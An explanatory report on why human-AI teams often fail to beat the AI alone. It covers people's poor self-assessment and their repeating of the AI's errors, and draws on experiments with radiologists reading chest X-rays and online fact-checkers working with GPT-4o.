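# How misjudging one's own ability and repeating the AI's errors limit human-AI teams

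## What human-AI complementarity requires and how it is measured

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system are more accurate together than either is alone. A radiologist and an image classifier, for instance, both misread some X-rays. If they misread different ones, a radiologist who sees the classifier's output could correct its mistakes and accept its help elsewhere, and the pair would outperform either one alone. The same reasoning applies to fact-checking, forecasting and checking the work of AI models.

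Under the strict standard for complementarity, a human-AI team must be more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*). Many experiments use a weaker standard, that people do better with AI than without it. This is easy to meet when the AI is more accurate than the person. Someone who is right 70% of the time can gain ten percentage points just by copying an AI that is right 80% of the time. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pools the results of 420 papers, found that teams tend to meet the weaker standard but not the strict one.

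Two human tendencies could explain much of that failure. People's self-assessment, their estimate of how accurate they are on one answer or a whole task, is often wrong, so they keep answers they should drop, and vice versa. People who have seen the AI's output also tend to repeat its errors. In this report, "error mirroring" means giving the AI's wrong answer when one would have been right without the AI.

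### Where complementarity comes from

Combining a person's answers with an AI's can help only if those answers sometimes differ. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) traces these differences to two sources, information and ability. A radiologist can talk to the patient and learn things that are not available to a model that reads only the scan. Even with the same information, a person and a model may process it differently, since a model can detect tiny variations in data and a person can learn a task from a few trials.

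Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in an experiment. For information, they trained a model to predict house prices from the address, the size and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, but not from photographs. For each of 15 houses, online participants estimated the price, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final price. Only some participants saw a photograph of each house. The model alone was off by $163,080 on average. Teams without photographs were off by $160,095, too small an improvement to distinguish from chance, and teams with photographs by $148,009. The photographs improved people's own estimates and also helped them combine the two prices. Participants with photographs achieved 45% of the error reduction possible from using their first price whenever it was closer than the model's, and those without achieved 34%.

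To study the role of ability, Hemmer and colleagues asked 144 participants to sort distorted pictures into 16 classes, such as dog or airplane. They built two models with the same error rate on the test pictures, 26.7%, and trained one to do well on pictures that people find hard. People working alone misclassified about 30% of the pictures. Teams had an error rate of 24.7% with the ordinary model and 14.6% with the model trained to complement people. But participants who worked with the complementary model more often changed its correct answers to wrong ones, perhaps because they had seen it fail on pictures that looked easy to them.

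Both experiments show that complementarity is possible. The picture task was unusually favourable, though, because the person and the complementary model were about equally accurate and were both wrong on only about 2% of answers.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

Sorting a task's cases into four groups (both right, only the human right, only the AI right, and both wrong) shows how much a human-AI team could gain. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study of people who rate AI models' work, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of cases where only the human is right the opportunity (Ω) and the share where only the AI is right the risk (R). They compare real teams with an oracle, an imaginary selector that picks the right answer whenever either the human or the AI has it.

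The oracle's gain follows from simple subtraction. Let *b* be the share of cases that both get right. The human's accuracy is then *b* + Ω, the AI's is *b* + R, and the oracle's is *b* + Ω + R. The oracle therefore beats the AI by Ω and the human by R. Its gain over the better source is the smaller of the two:

$$(b+\Omega+R)-\max(b+\Omega,\;b+R)=\min(\Omega,\;R)$$

So accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether a team is worth forming. Suppose two sources are each right on 80 cases in 100. If they fail on the same 20 cases, the oracle also gets 80 right, but if they never fail on the same case, it gets all 100 right. Shi and colleagues measure this overlap as excess joint error, the share of cases where both are wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. With both accuracies held fixed, each additional percentage point of excess joint error lowers both the opportunity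 and the risk by one point.

A very accurate AI also leaves the team little room to improve on it, however good the person is. If the AI is right on 98 cases in 100, the team can get at most two more right.

### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI face 100 cases. Both are right on 60, only the person on 10, only the AI on 20, and neither on 10. The person alone therefore scores 70 and the AI alone 80. The opportunity is 10 cases and the risk is 20, so the oracle scores 90. The table shows how many cases in each group are answered correctly by the person, the AI, the oracle and three imperfect teams in which the person makes the final decision.

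| Who decides | Both right (60) | Human only (10) | AI only (20) | Both wrong (10) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| AI alone | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Oracle | 60 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Team: person wrongly keeps own answer in half of the AI-only cases | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Team: person copies the AI in 8 of the 10 human-only cases | 60 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 82 |
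| Team: person does both | 60 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 72 |

A team's score equals the AI's score, plus the cases that only the human gets right and where the human's answer prevails, minus the cases that only the AI gets right but where the human's answer prevails. Poor self-assessment in the cases that only the AI gets right is enough to eliminate the team's advantage over the AI alone. Repeating the AI's errors reduces that advantage to 2 points. A person with both faults adds 2 points and loses 10, which leaves the team 8 points below the AI alone.

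That person defers to the AI at a nearly ideal rate, siding with it in 18 of the 30 cases where the two sources disagree, while the oracle does so in 20. The team still performs worst of the three because the person defers in the wrong cases. Advice to trust the AI more, or less, would not fix this.

The oracle is a fair upper limit when the person only accepts or rejects the AI's verdict, because the team is then choosing between two existing answers. A team that can discuss a case might also solve some of the 10 where both are wrong. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and a model that reports no cancer, where exchanging reasons leads to the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) provides similar evidence that conversation can help, since people working with a chatbot did better than they had alone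 even on questions that the chatbot could not solve by itself.

### Calibration and discrimination

In this example, a team that knows only the two overall accuracies does best by following the AI every time, so it cannot score above 80. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule based only on each side's overall accuracy cannot, in general, produce complementarity. The person needs some sign, in each case, of who is more likely to be right. Confidence is the obvious candidate, and it can be good or bad in two separate ways.

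Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Sort a source's *N* answers into *M* bins by stated confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers, *n*:

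$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_m-\mathrm{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

A score of zero is perfect. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so it does not distinguish overconfidence (confidence above accuracy) from underconfidence (confidence below accuracy).

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call it metacognitive sensitivity and measure it with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

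Three invented sources show the difference. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

- Source A states 70% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero and its AUC is 0.5. It is perfectly honest about its average and gives no hint as to which 30 answers are wrong.
- Source B states 90% on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 are right. Its calibration error is also zero, but its AUC is about 0.74.
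- Source C gives the same answers as B and states 100% and 80% in place of 90% and 50%. It is overconfident by 20 points on average, so its calibration error is 0.20. Its AUC is still 0.74.

C's confidence is easy to correct, because anyone with a record of its past answers can read 100% as 90% and 80% as 50%. This kind of relabelling doesn't help with A. Li and Steyvers similarly note that rescaling an AI model's confidence after training can often improve calibration, but better discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

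Suppose a person who is right 65% of the time on every kind of question, and knows it, works with A or B on 100 questions. With A, the person does best by always following the AI, which gets 70 right. With B, the person does best by following the 50 answers that are 90% likely to be right and overruling the 50 that are 50% likely to be right. This gets 45 right in the first group and between 32 and 33 in the second, about 77 in all. A and B have the same accuracy and the same calibration error, but B adds about seven points more to the team. Li and Steyvers show mathematically that a less accurate AI with better discrimination can be the better partner, and they found such cases in an experiment where 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation.

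Their derivation assumes that the person is perfectly calibrated. If the person isn't, the benefit of B can vanish. Someone who is right 65% of the time but believes they are right 95% of the time will keep every answer and score 65%. Someone with the same accuracy who believes they are right 40% of the time will follow B on every question and score 70%. The AI's confidence is the same in both cases, but people waste it because they compare it with a false estimate of their own accuracy.

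### Why error mirroring needs an unassisted baseline

A person has mirrored the AI's error only if they would have been right without the AI, and their final answer alone cannot establish that.

The most common measure of over-reliance doesn't separate errors people copy from the AI from errors they would have made alone. It counts every case in which both the AI's advice and the person's final answer are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 10 used this measure. In the worked example, the AI is wrong on 20 cases. If the questions are yes-or-no and the person never looks at the AI's answers, they are still wrong on 10 of the 20, so they score 50% for over-reliance even though the AI had no influence. If they copy the AI on 8 of the 10 cases they would have got right alone, they score 90%, but only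 8 of their 18 errors are copied. A weaker worker who would fail on 16 of the 20 alone scores 80% without seeing any advice.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that without measuring how people perform before they see the AI, nobody can separate reliance from mistakes people would have made anyway. They use two ratios that require the person's first answer, and each isolates one of the two faults. Relative self-reliance is the share of human-only cases in which the person keeps the right answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of AI-only cases in which the person switches to the right answer. The copier in the example has a relative self-reliance of 0.2, and the person who keeps half of the wrong answers has a relative AI reliance of 0.5.

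Hemmer and colleagues asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's in both experiments. They acknowledge that this procedure may change behaviour, since people who see the AI's answer at the outset may put less thought into the task than people who have to answer first. The design could therefore understate how much people mirror an AI whose output is on the screen from the start, as it often is in practice. It also cannot show whether the advice influenced people whose first answer already agreed with it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

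The alternative is to have a separate group do the same cases with no AI. This leaves the assisted group's behaviour undisturbed, but it cannot show which individual changed which answer, and the two groups must be comparable. The results must also be split by whether the AI was right, because an overall gain can hide a loss on the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose that in the worked example an assisted group adopts the AI's answer in all 20 AI-only cases and in 8 of the 10 human-only cases. Its accuracy is 82, against 70 for the unassisted group, but on the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, it gets only 2 right, against 10 for the unassisted group. An oracle choosing between the assisted answers and the AI's could score at most 82, compared with 90 if it used the unassisted answers.

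## Radiologists who read X-rays with AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Some of the radiologists read the same X-rays both ways, so the researchers could also study how the predictions changed those radiologists' assessments. They attribute the lack of improvement to two errors in how radiologists combine the AI's information with their own.

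### The experiment

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each possible finding and uses only the image, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI did not.

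The radiologists also gave a probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem in the heart or the central part of the chest).

Agarwal and colleagues used three designs, each with a weakness that another avoids.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Weakness |
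|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 15 different patients in each of the four conditions | Never read the same patient with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | Read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Might remember earlier readings |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | Got a second look at the same time as the AI's prediction |

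The gaps in design 2 are washout periods, meant to let radiologists forget what they had seen. They seem to have worked, since an AI prediction moved radiologists' assessments towards it in the session where it was shown, but not when they next read that patient's X-ray.

Most chest findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai. The specialists read all 324 cases with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

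Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions and had to correctly answer questions about the task and the AI. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, so general distrust is unlikely to explain much of what happened.

### Effects on accuracy

The AI's AUC, which here measures how well its probabilities separate patients with a finding from those without it, was 0.85. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own readings would have reached 0.88, which is better than 86% of the radiologists. Working together could therefore have helped, but not by much. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) shows the same potential in other chest X-rays, where radiologists' reports and five AI models' predictions each contained useful information that the other lacked.

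Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if absent. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own assessments moved closer to them, with the average distance falling from 0.212 to 0.172. They also spent about 4% longer on each case. But overall they did not meet even the weaker standard of doing better with AI than without it.

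Seeing the AI's predictions helped radiologists in some cases and hurt them in others, and these effects cancel out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain, with a predicted probability in the middle of the range.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI's predictions helped radiologists who had been uncertain and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because chance could produce some of the same pattern. A radiologist who by chance gives a healthy patient an unusually low probability on one reading will tend to give a higher one on another, with or without AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show how strongly such regression to the mean can distort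 comparisons in this dataset. Splitting the results by the AI's confidence avoids this problem because the AI's prediction for a patient never changes.

Yu and colleagues, who analysed 140 of the same radiologists on 15 findings, also sorted the readings by how wrong the AI was. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average on a scale from 0 to 100, AI help reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the prediction was off by more than 80 points, AI help increased their error by 16.8 points. This is at least partly error mirroring, because the radiologists had been closer to the truth without the AI. But such large AI errors contributed little to the average because they were rare. There were 371 such readings, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate group.

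### How to combine two opinions about one X-ray

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The reasoner multiplies the odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the finding is present than if it is absent.

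Suppose a finding is as likely as not before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist then puts its probability at 75%, and the AI puts it at 80%. Because the starting odds were even, these correspond to likelihood ratios of 3 and 4. If the two opinions rest on independent evidence, the combined odds are 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, or 92%.

But suppose the AI has already used everything the radiologist saw, plus some detail the radiologist missed. Then the radiologist's opinion adds nothing, and the correct probability stays at the AI's 80%. For someone who already knows what the radiologist knows, the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of only 4/3, because it raises the odds from 3:1 to 4:1. We should expect some overlap like this, since a radiologist and an image classifier look at the same picture.

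Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each term can then have its own weight. Agarwal and colleagues take this form from the economist David Grether, who used it in 1980 to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=b\,\log L_{\text{AI}}+d\,\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>before</sub> is the radiologist's probability without the AI, *p*<sub>after</sub> is their probability after seeing its prediction, and *L*<sub>AI</sub> is the likelihood ratio they assign to that prediction. The ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that accounts for overlap. In the example, that ratio is 4/3.

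Automation neglect means giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own, so *b* is smaller than *d*. Signal dependence neglect means treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own when both rest partly on the same information. A radiologist who makes this second mistake uses a likelihood ratio of 4 when the correct ratio is 4/3.

Automation neglect on its own wastes information but does no harm. If the radiologist in the example uses the correct ratio of 4/3 but gives it a weight of only 0.26, they move from 75% to 76%, which is still closer to the correct 80%. Neglect doesn't make their decisions worse either. Suppose a radiologist recommends treatment above some probability threshold. If a weak response to the AI moves them across it, the full response would have too. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for any threshold, as long as radiologists give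 their own evidence its proper weight. Giving the AI too much weight can do harm, because the radiologist may overshoot.

Signal dependence neglect can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding occurs in 15% of patients, and the radiologist estimates a 50% chance that this patient has it. The AI, which has used everything the radiologist saw, predicts 40%, so the radiologist should lower their estimate to 40%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will count it in favour of the finding, because 40% is far above the usual 15%. They will give it a likelihood ratio of about 3.8 and raise their estimate to 79%, which is further from the right answer than their original 50%.

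In this case, automation neglect limits the damage. Because the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, their estimate rises to 59% instead of 79%. Persuading radiologists to give the AI more weight would therefore make cases like this worse, unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

### Which errors the radiologists made

To apply the model, Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate what an ideal reasoner would have concluded in each case. They trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's predictions and the probabilities the radiologist gave without AI. They then compared its estimates with the probabilities that radiologists in designs 2 and 3 gave after seeing the AI's predictions.

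In the version of the model that fits best, the radiologist makes both errors. They treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own and give it a weight of 0.26, while giving their own evidence a weight of 0.88. Two versions in which the radiologist allows for overlap between the two fit far worse.

Only the version with signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own, reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own probabilities on average, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings, a radiologist who ignores the overlap would be expected to move in the opposite direction from the ideal reasoner. Seeing the AI's prediction increased error in those readings by 0.042. An ideal reasoner would have reduced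 it by 0.085, and a radiologist with automation neglect alone by 0.060.

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists revised downwards on average, and their accuracy improved. This suggests that the same pattern is not explained by a fear of being sued for a missed diagnosis, which might make radiologists willing to revise upwards but not downwards.

The case for automation neglect is less secure. The weight of 0.26 uses the radiologists' stated probabilities without correcting them for miscalibration. When Agarwal and colleagues made that correction before estimating the weights, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.60 and the radiologist's own had 0.64, so the preference for their own evidence mostly disappeared. The version that ignores overlap still fitted best, so the finding that radiologists count shared evidence twice holds after the correction.

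Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that the radiologists' under-response came almost entirely from neglect of the AI. She said long practice had made them appropriately sensitive to their own evidence, unlike fact-checkers, who overrated theirs. The corrected weights make that explanation, and therefore the role of poor self-assessment, less certain, because the amount of neglect depends on how well radiologists' stated probabilities reflect what they know.

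There is also some evidence that radiologists with better self-assessment gain more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists on 15 findings, most of them rare. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration, which is as large as the average gain. But this is a correlation, and it is no longer statistically significant when Martin measures calibration by the expected calibration error.

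### Sending each case to the radiologist or the AI

If seeing the AI's predictions helps radiologists so little, a hospital could instead use the predictions to decide who reads each case. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best rule for assigning each case, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per case and tried a wide range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

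For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51% of the total, and in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. This is because radiologists are more accurate than the AI when it is uncertain, and seeing an uncertain prediction makes them less accurate. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction helps radiologists, but the AI alone does even better and costs nothing.

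If radiologists were ideal reasoners, the rule would assign many more cases to a radiologist with the AI's prediction once a missed diagnosis cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would only have agreed with it.

Routing can therefore achieve some of the complementarity that the radiologists did not achieve by looking at the predictions. The rule that minimises serious errors makes fewer of them than radiologists or the AI alone, and saves $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case compared with having radiologists read everything. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) supports the idea with a different set of chest X-rays. Its radiologists did not outperform the algorithms on average, but for three findings, at least two radiologists did better than the algorithms on a sizable minority of patients.

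The calculation makes two important simplifications. It treats one finding at a time, but a real X-ray may show several, and the AI may be confident about one and uncertain about another. It also assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment. But radiologists who know that the AI has handled the easy cases may become more inclined to see disease in the remaining patients.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped run the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since called for separating the roles of the AI and the radiologist in an editorial in the Radiological Society of North America's journal (RSNA, 2025). According to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, one way they propose to divide the work on a single case is for the AI to gather clinical context from health records before the radiologist interprets the image. This would give radiologists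 more of the clinical history that helped them in the experiment, without showing them a second opinion on the same image.

Moehring also suggested to Krass that people could be trained to combine probabilities, and that AI could be trained to focus on information people are not already using. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, radiologists would no longer be wrong to treat it as independent. Hemmer and colleagues took a step in that direction by training an image model on pictures people find hard, although their goal was a model that made different errors from people, not one that used independent evidence.

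### Limits of the evidence

The AI's lead over the radiologists was measured against the judgment of five specialists, not confirmed disease, and it depends heavily on that choice of standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists with the consensus of the other participants reading without AI, the AI fell from the 78th percentile of radiologists to between the 43rd and the 48th. Under this standard, seeing the AI's predictions increased error on average, by 0.008 if the consensus came from readings with clinical history and by 0.019 if it came from readings without it. This standard favors the radiologists, because it counts any mistake that most of them make as correct. Under a third standard, the specialists' average probability without the yes-or-no cutoff, the AI gave a small benefit of 0.006. The average effect of the AI could thus be slightly good or slightly bad, but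 it is not a large gain under any of these standards.

The benefit of clinical history is also uncertain. The specialists had read the history, so showing it to the radiologists could make the two groups agree more even if it made neither more accurate. History did not help when the radiologists were judged against the consensus of participants who saw only the X-ray. But that comparison can understate the benefit, because radiologists would get no credit for anything true that they could learn only from the history.

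CheXpert, which dates from 2019, gave radiologists only probabilities, without marking the suspicious area or explaining its predictions. Current systems can be quite different. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes one built on a language model. Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that the argument would change entirely once medical AI could handle the range of tasks that a senior resident does. A more accurate AI would also leave radiologists fewer errors to correct, which would favour giving more cases to the AI alone. But radiologists would not learn to allow for overlapping evidence just because the predictions improved. Other AI systems have also had disappointing results. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pools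 studies of three-dimensional breast X-rays, found no significant improvement when radiologists had AI assistance.

The experiment offers little evidence that practice corrects the errors. About 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools for radiology before, but Yu and colleagues found that neither prior use nor years of experience predicted who would benefit. In design 2, the AI's effect on accuracy did not change detectably over the four sessions. Practice at work might still correct the errors, because radiologists would use the AI daily for years and may later find out whether a diagnosis was right.

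Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations possible, because a rising rate of agreement does not show how often the radiologists were right to agree.

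## Fact-checkers who overrate their own information

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied amateur fact-checkers who could search the web, which the AI helping them could not do. Radiologists, by contrast, are experts who look at the same image as the AI. Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers made too little use of the AI, but mostly for a different reason. They gave its predictions about the right weight but treated their own information as far more reliable than it was.

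### The experiment

Participants judged whether statements from the FEVEROUS database were true or false. One group of annotators had written these claims based on Wikipedia text and tables, and another group had checked them. After removing unsuitable items, Agarwal and colleagues had 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true.

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. For each statement, the researchers took the probability the model gave to answering "true" rather than "false", then calibrated these probabilities against the database. On its own, the AI classified 73.3% of statements correctly.

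Participants saw each statement with the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then used a slider to enter their own probability. Anything above 50% counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities improved their odds of winning another $20 in a lottery. They learned the right answer after every statement. The instructions explained that the AI was calibrated, and a quiz checked that participants understood this.

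In the first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, 1,501 people from the online research panel Prolific checked 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. Agarwal and colleagues used their answers to predict how accurate people and the AI would be under other ways of working together. In September 2024, they tested those predictions on 2,000 new people, who checked 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

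### Accuracy at each AI probability

In the first stage, people classified 73.5% of statements correctly, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate a function *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of *x* that it is true, and compare it with the AI's own accuracy at the same *x*. If the AI gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, it classifies the statement as false, and because the AI is calibrated, that classification is right 80% of the time. In general, the AI's accuracy is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The table gives some values from the first stage.

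| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people who see the probability, *V*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI when it was uncertain, because they had information of their own. When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone.

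That second result shows that people under-responded to the AI. Anyone who sees the AI's probability can match its accuracy by copying its verdict. They can do better by overriding it only when the AI's probability and their own evidence together make it more likely than not that the AI is wrong. So if *V*(*x*) is below the AI's accuracy, people are overriding it too often. Moehring told Krass that participants sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

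### Five ways to divide the work

*V* is also useful for designing a team. Suppose that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, however the designer arrived at it. Then *V*, together with a record of how often the AI gives each probability, is enough to predict the accuracy of any policy. If people decide every case and see every prediction, the team's accuracy is the average of *V*(*x*). If the designer can also let the AI decide some cases alone, the best achievable accuracy at each probability is

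$$W(x)=\max\{V(x),\;x,\;1-x\}$$

So the AI should decide alone when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the rest.

The curve *V* is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends, so people do better when they see the AI's separate predictions than when they see only an average of them. If they know only that 65% of all statements are true, their predicted accuracy is 67.3%. It rises to 73.2% if the AI sorts the statements into three groups, in which 24%, 57% and 81% are true, and tells people which group each statement belongs to.

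Agarwal and colleagues tested the five policies in the table. When a policy lets the AI judge some statements alone, the result combines the AI's expected accuracy on those statements with people's answers on the rest.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
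| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and know only that 65% of statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were close. The clearest miss was for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI is confident about are also a little easier for people.

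People were 3.5 percentage points more accurate when they saw the AI's probability, so these teams, unlike the radiologists, met the weaker standard for complementarity. They did not meet the strict standard, because their accuracy of 72.3% was still a point below that of the AI alone. Routing, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the others, met the strict standard, with accuracy 1.6 points higher than the AI's.

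Almost all of that gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on their share of the statements added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI is unsure about these statements, so its probability gives people little useful information. On the statements where its probability is informative, the team does better when the AI decides alone.

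Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating the AI's confidence to counter under-response would help only while people took the numbers at face value. The designer could, for example, show 100% whenever the AI's true probability was 75% or more. The best such scheme would reach 74.7% accuracy if people believed it, compared with a predicted 73.5% for honest probabilities. Once people learned to see through it, accuracy would drop to 73.3%, because they could no longer tell a 75% case from a 95% one.

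### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

Because *V* describes people and not any particular AI, it can also be used to estimate the effect of a better model. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's predictions on 5,000 of the statements with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, without rerunning the experiment. The table gives their estimates for Sol with web search.

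| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the better model, the gain from involving people falls from more than two points to less than half a point. People would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but most of these are close to the cutoff, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. Under-response also does more harm. Giving people the final say on every statement raises GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.8 points but lowers Sol's by 3.4.

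Even this may be too favourable to people. The estimate assumes that people would do as well with Sol as they did with GPT-4o whenever the two models gave the same probability. But Sol can search the web, as the participants did, so their searches would more often turn up something it had already found. Sol's accuracy is probably also higher than 86.4%. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. People would probably have even less to add to the stronger models that have appeared since.

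### Separating overconfidence from distrust of the AI

*V* shows that people under-respond to the AI, but not why. They might overrate their own evidence or underrate the AI's.

Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false before anyone checks it. A person finds evidence that is 70% reliable and points to "true", while an AI that is 80% reliable answers "false". If the two are independent, the odds that the statement is true are 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, a probability of 37%, so the person should answer "false". If the person treats their own evidence as 90% reliable, the odds become 9 × 1/4 = 9/4, a probability of 69%, and they answer "true". They also answer "true" if they judge their own evidence correctly but treat the AI as only 60% reliable, because the odds are then 7/3 × 2/3 = 14/9, a probability of 61%.

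| Probability that the person gives to "true" | AI says "false" | No AI | AI says "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | 37% | 70% | 90% |
| Treats own evidence as 90% reliable | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| Treats the AI as 60% reliable | 61% | 70% | 78% |

Both mistakes lead to the same wrong choice when the AI says "false", so an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell which mistake the person made. The observer can tell from the answers the person gives without AI. The overconfident person reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, while the person who distrusts the AI reports 70%, which matches their accuracy.

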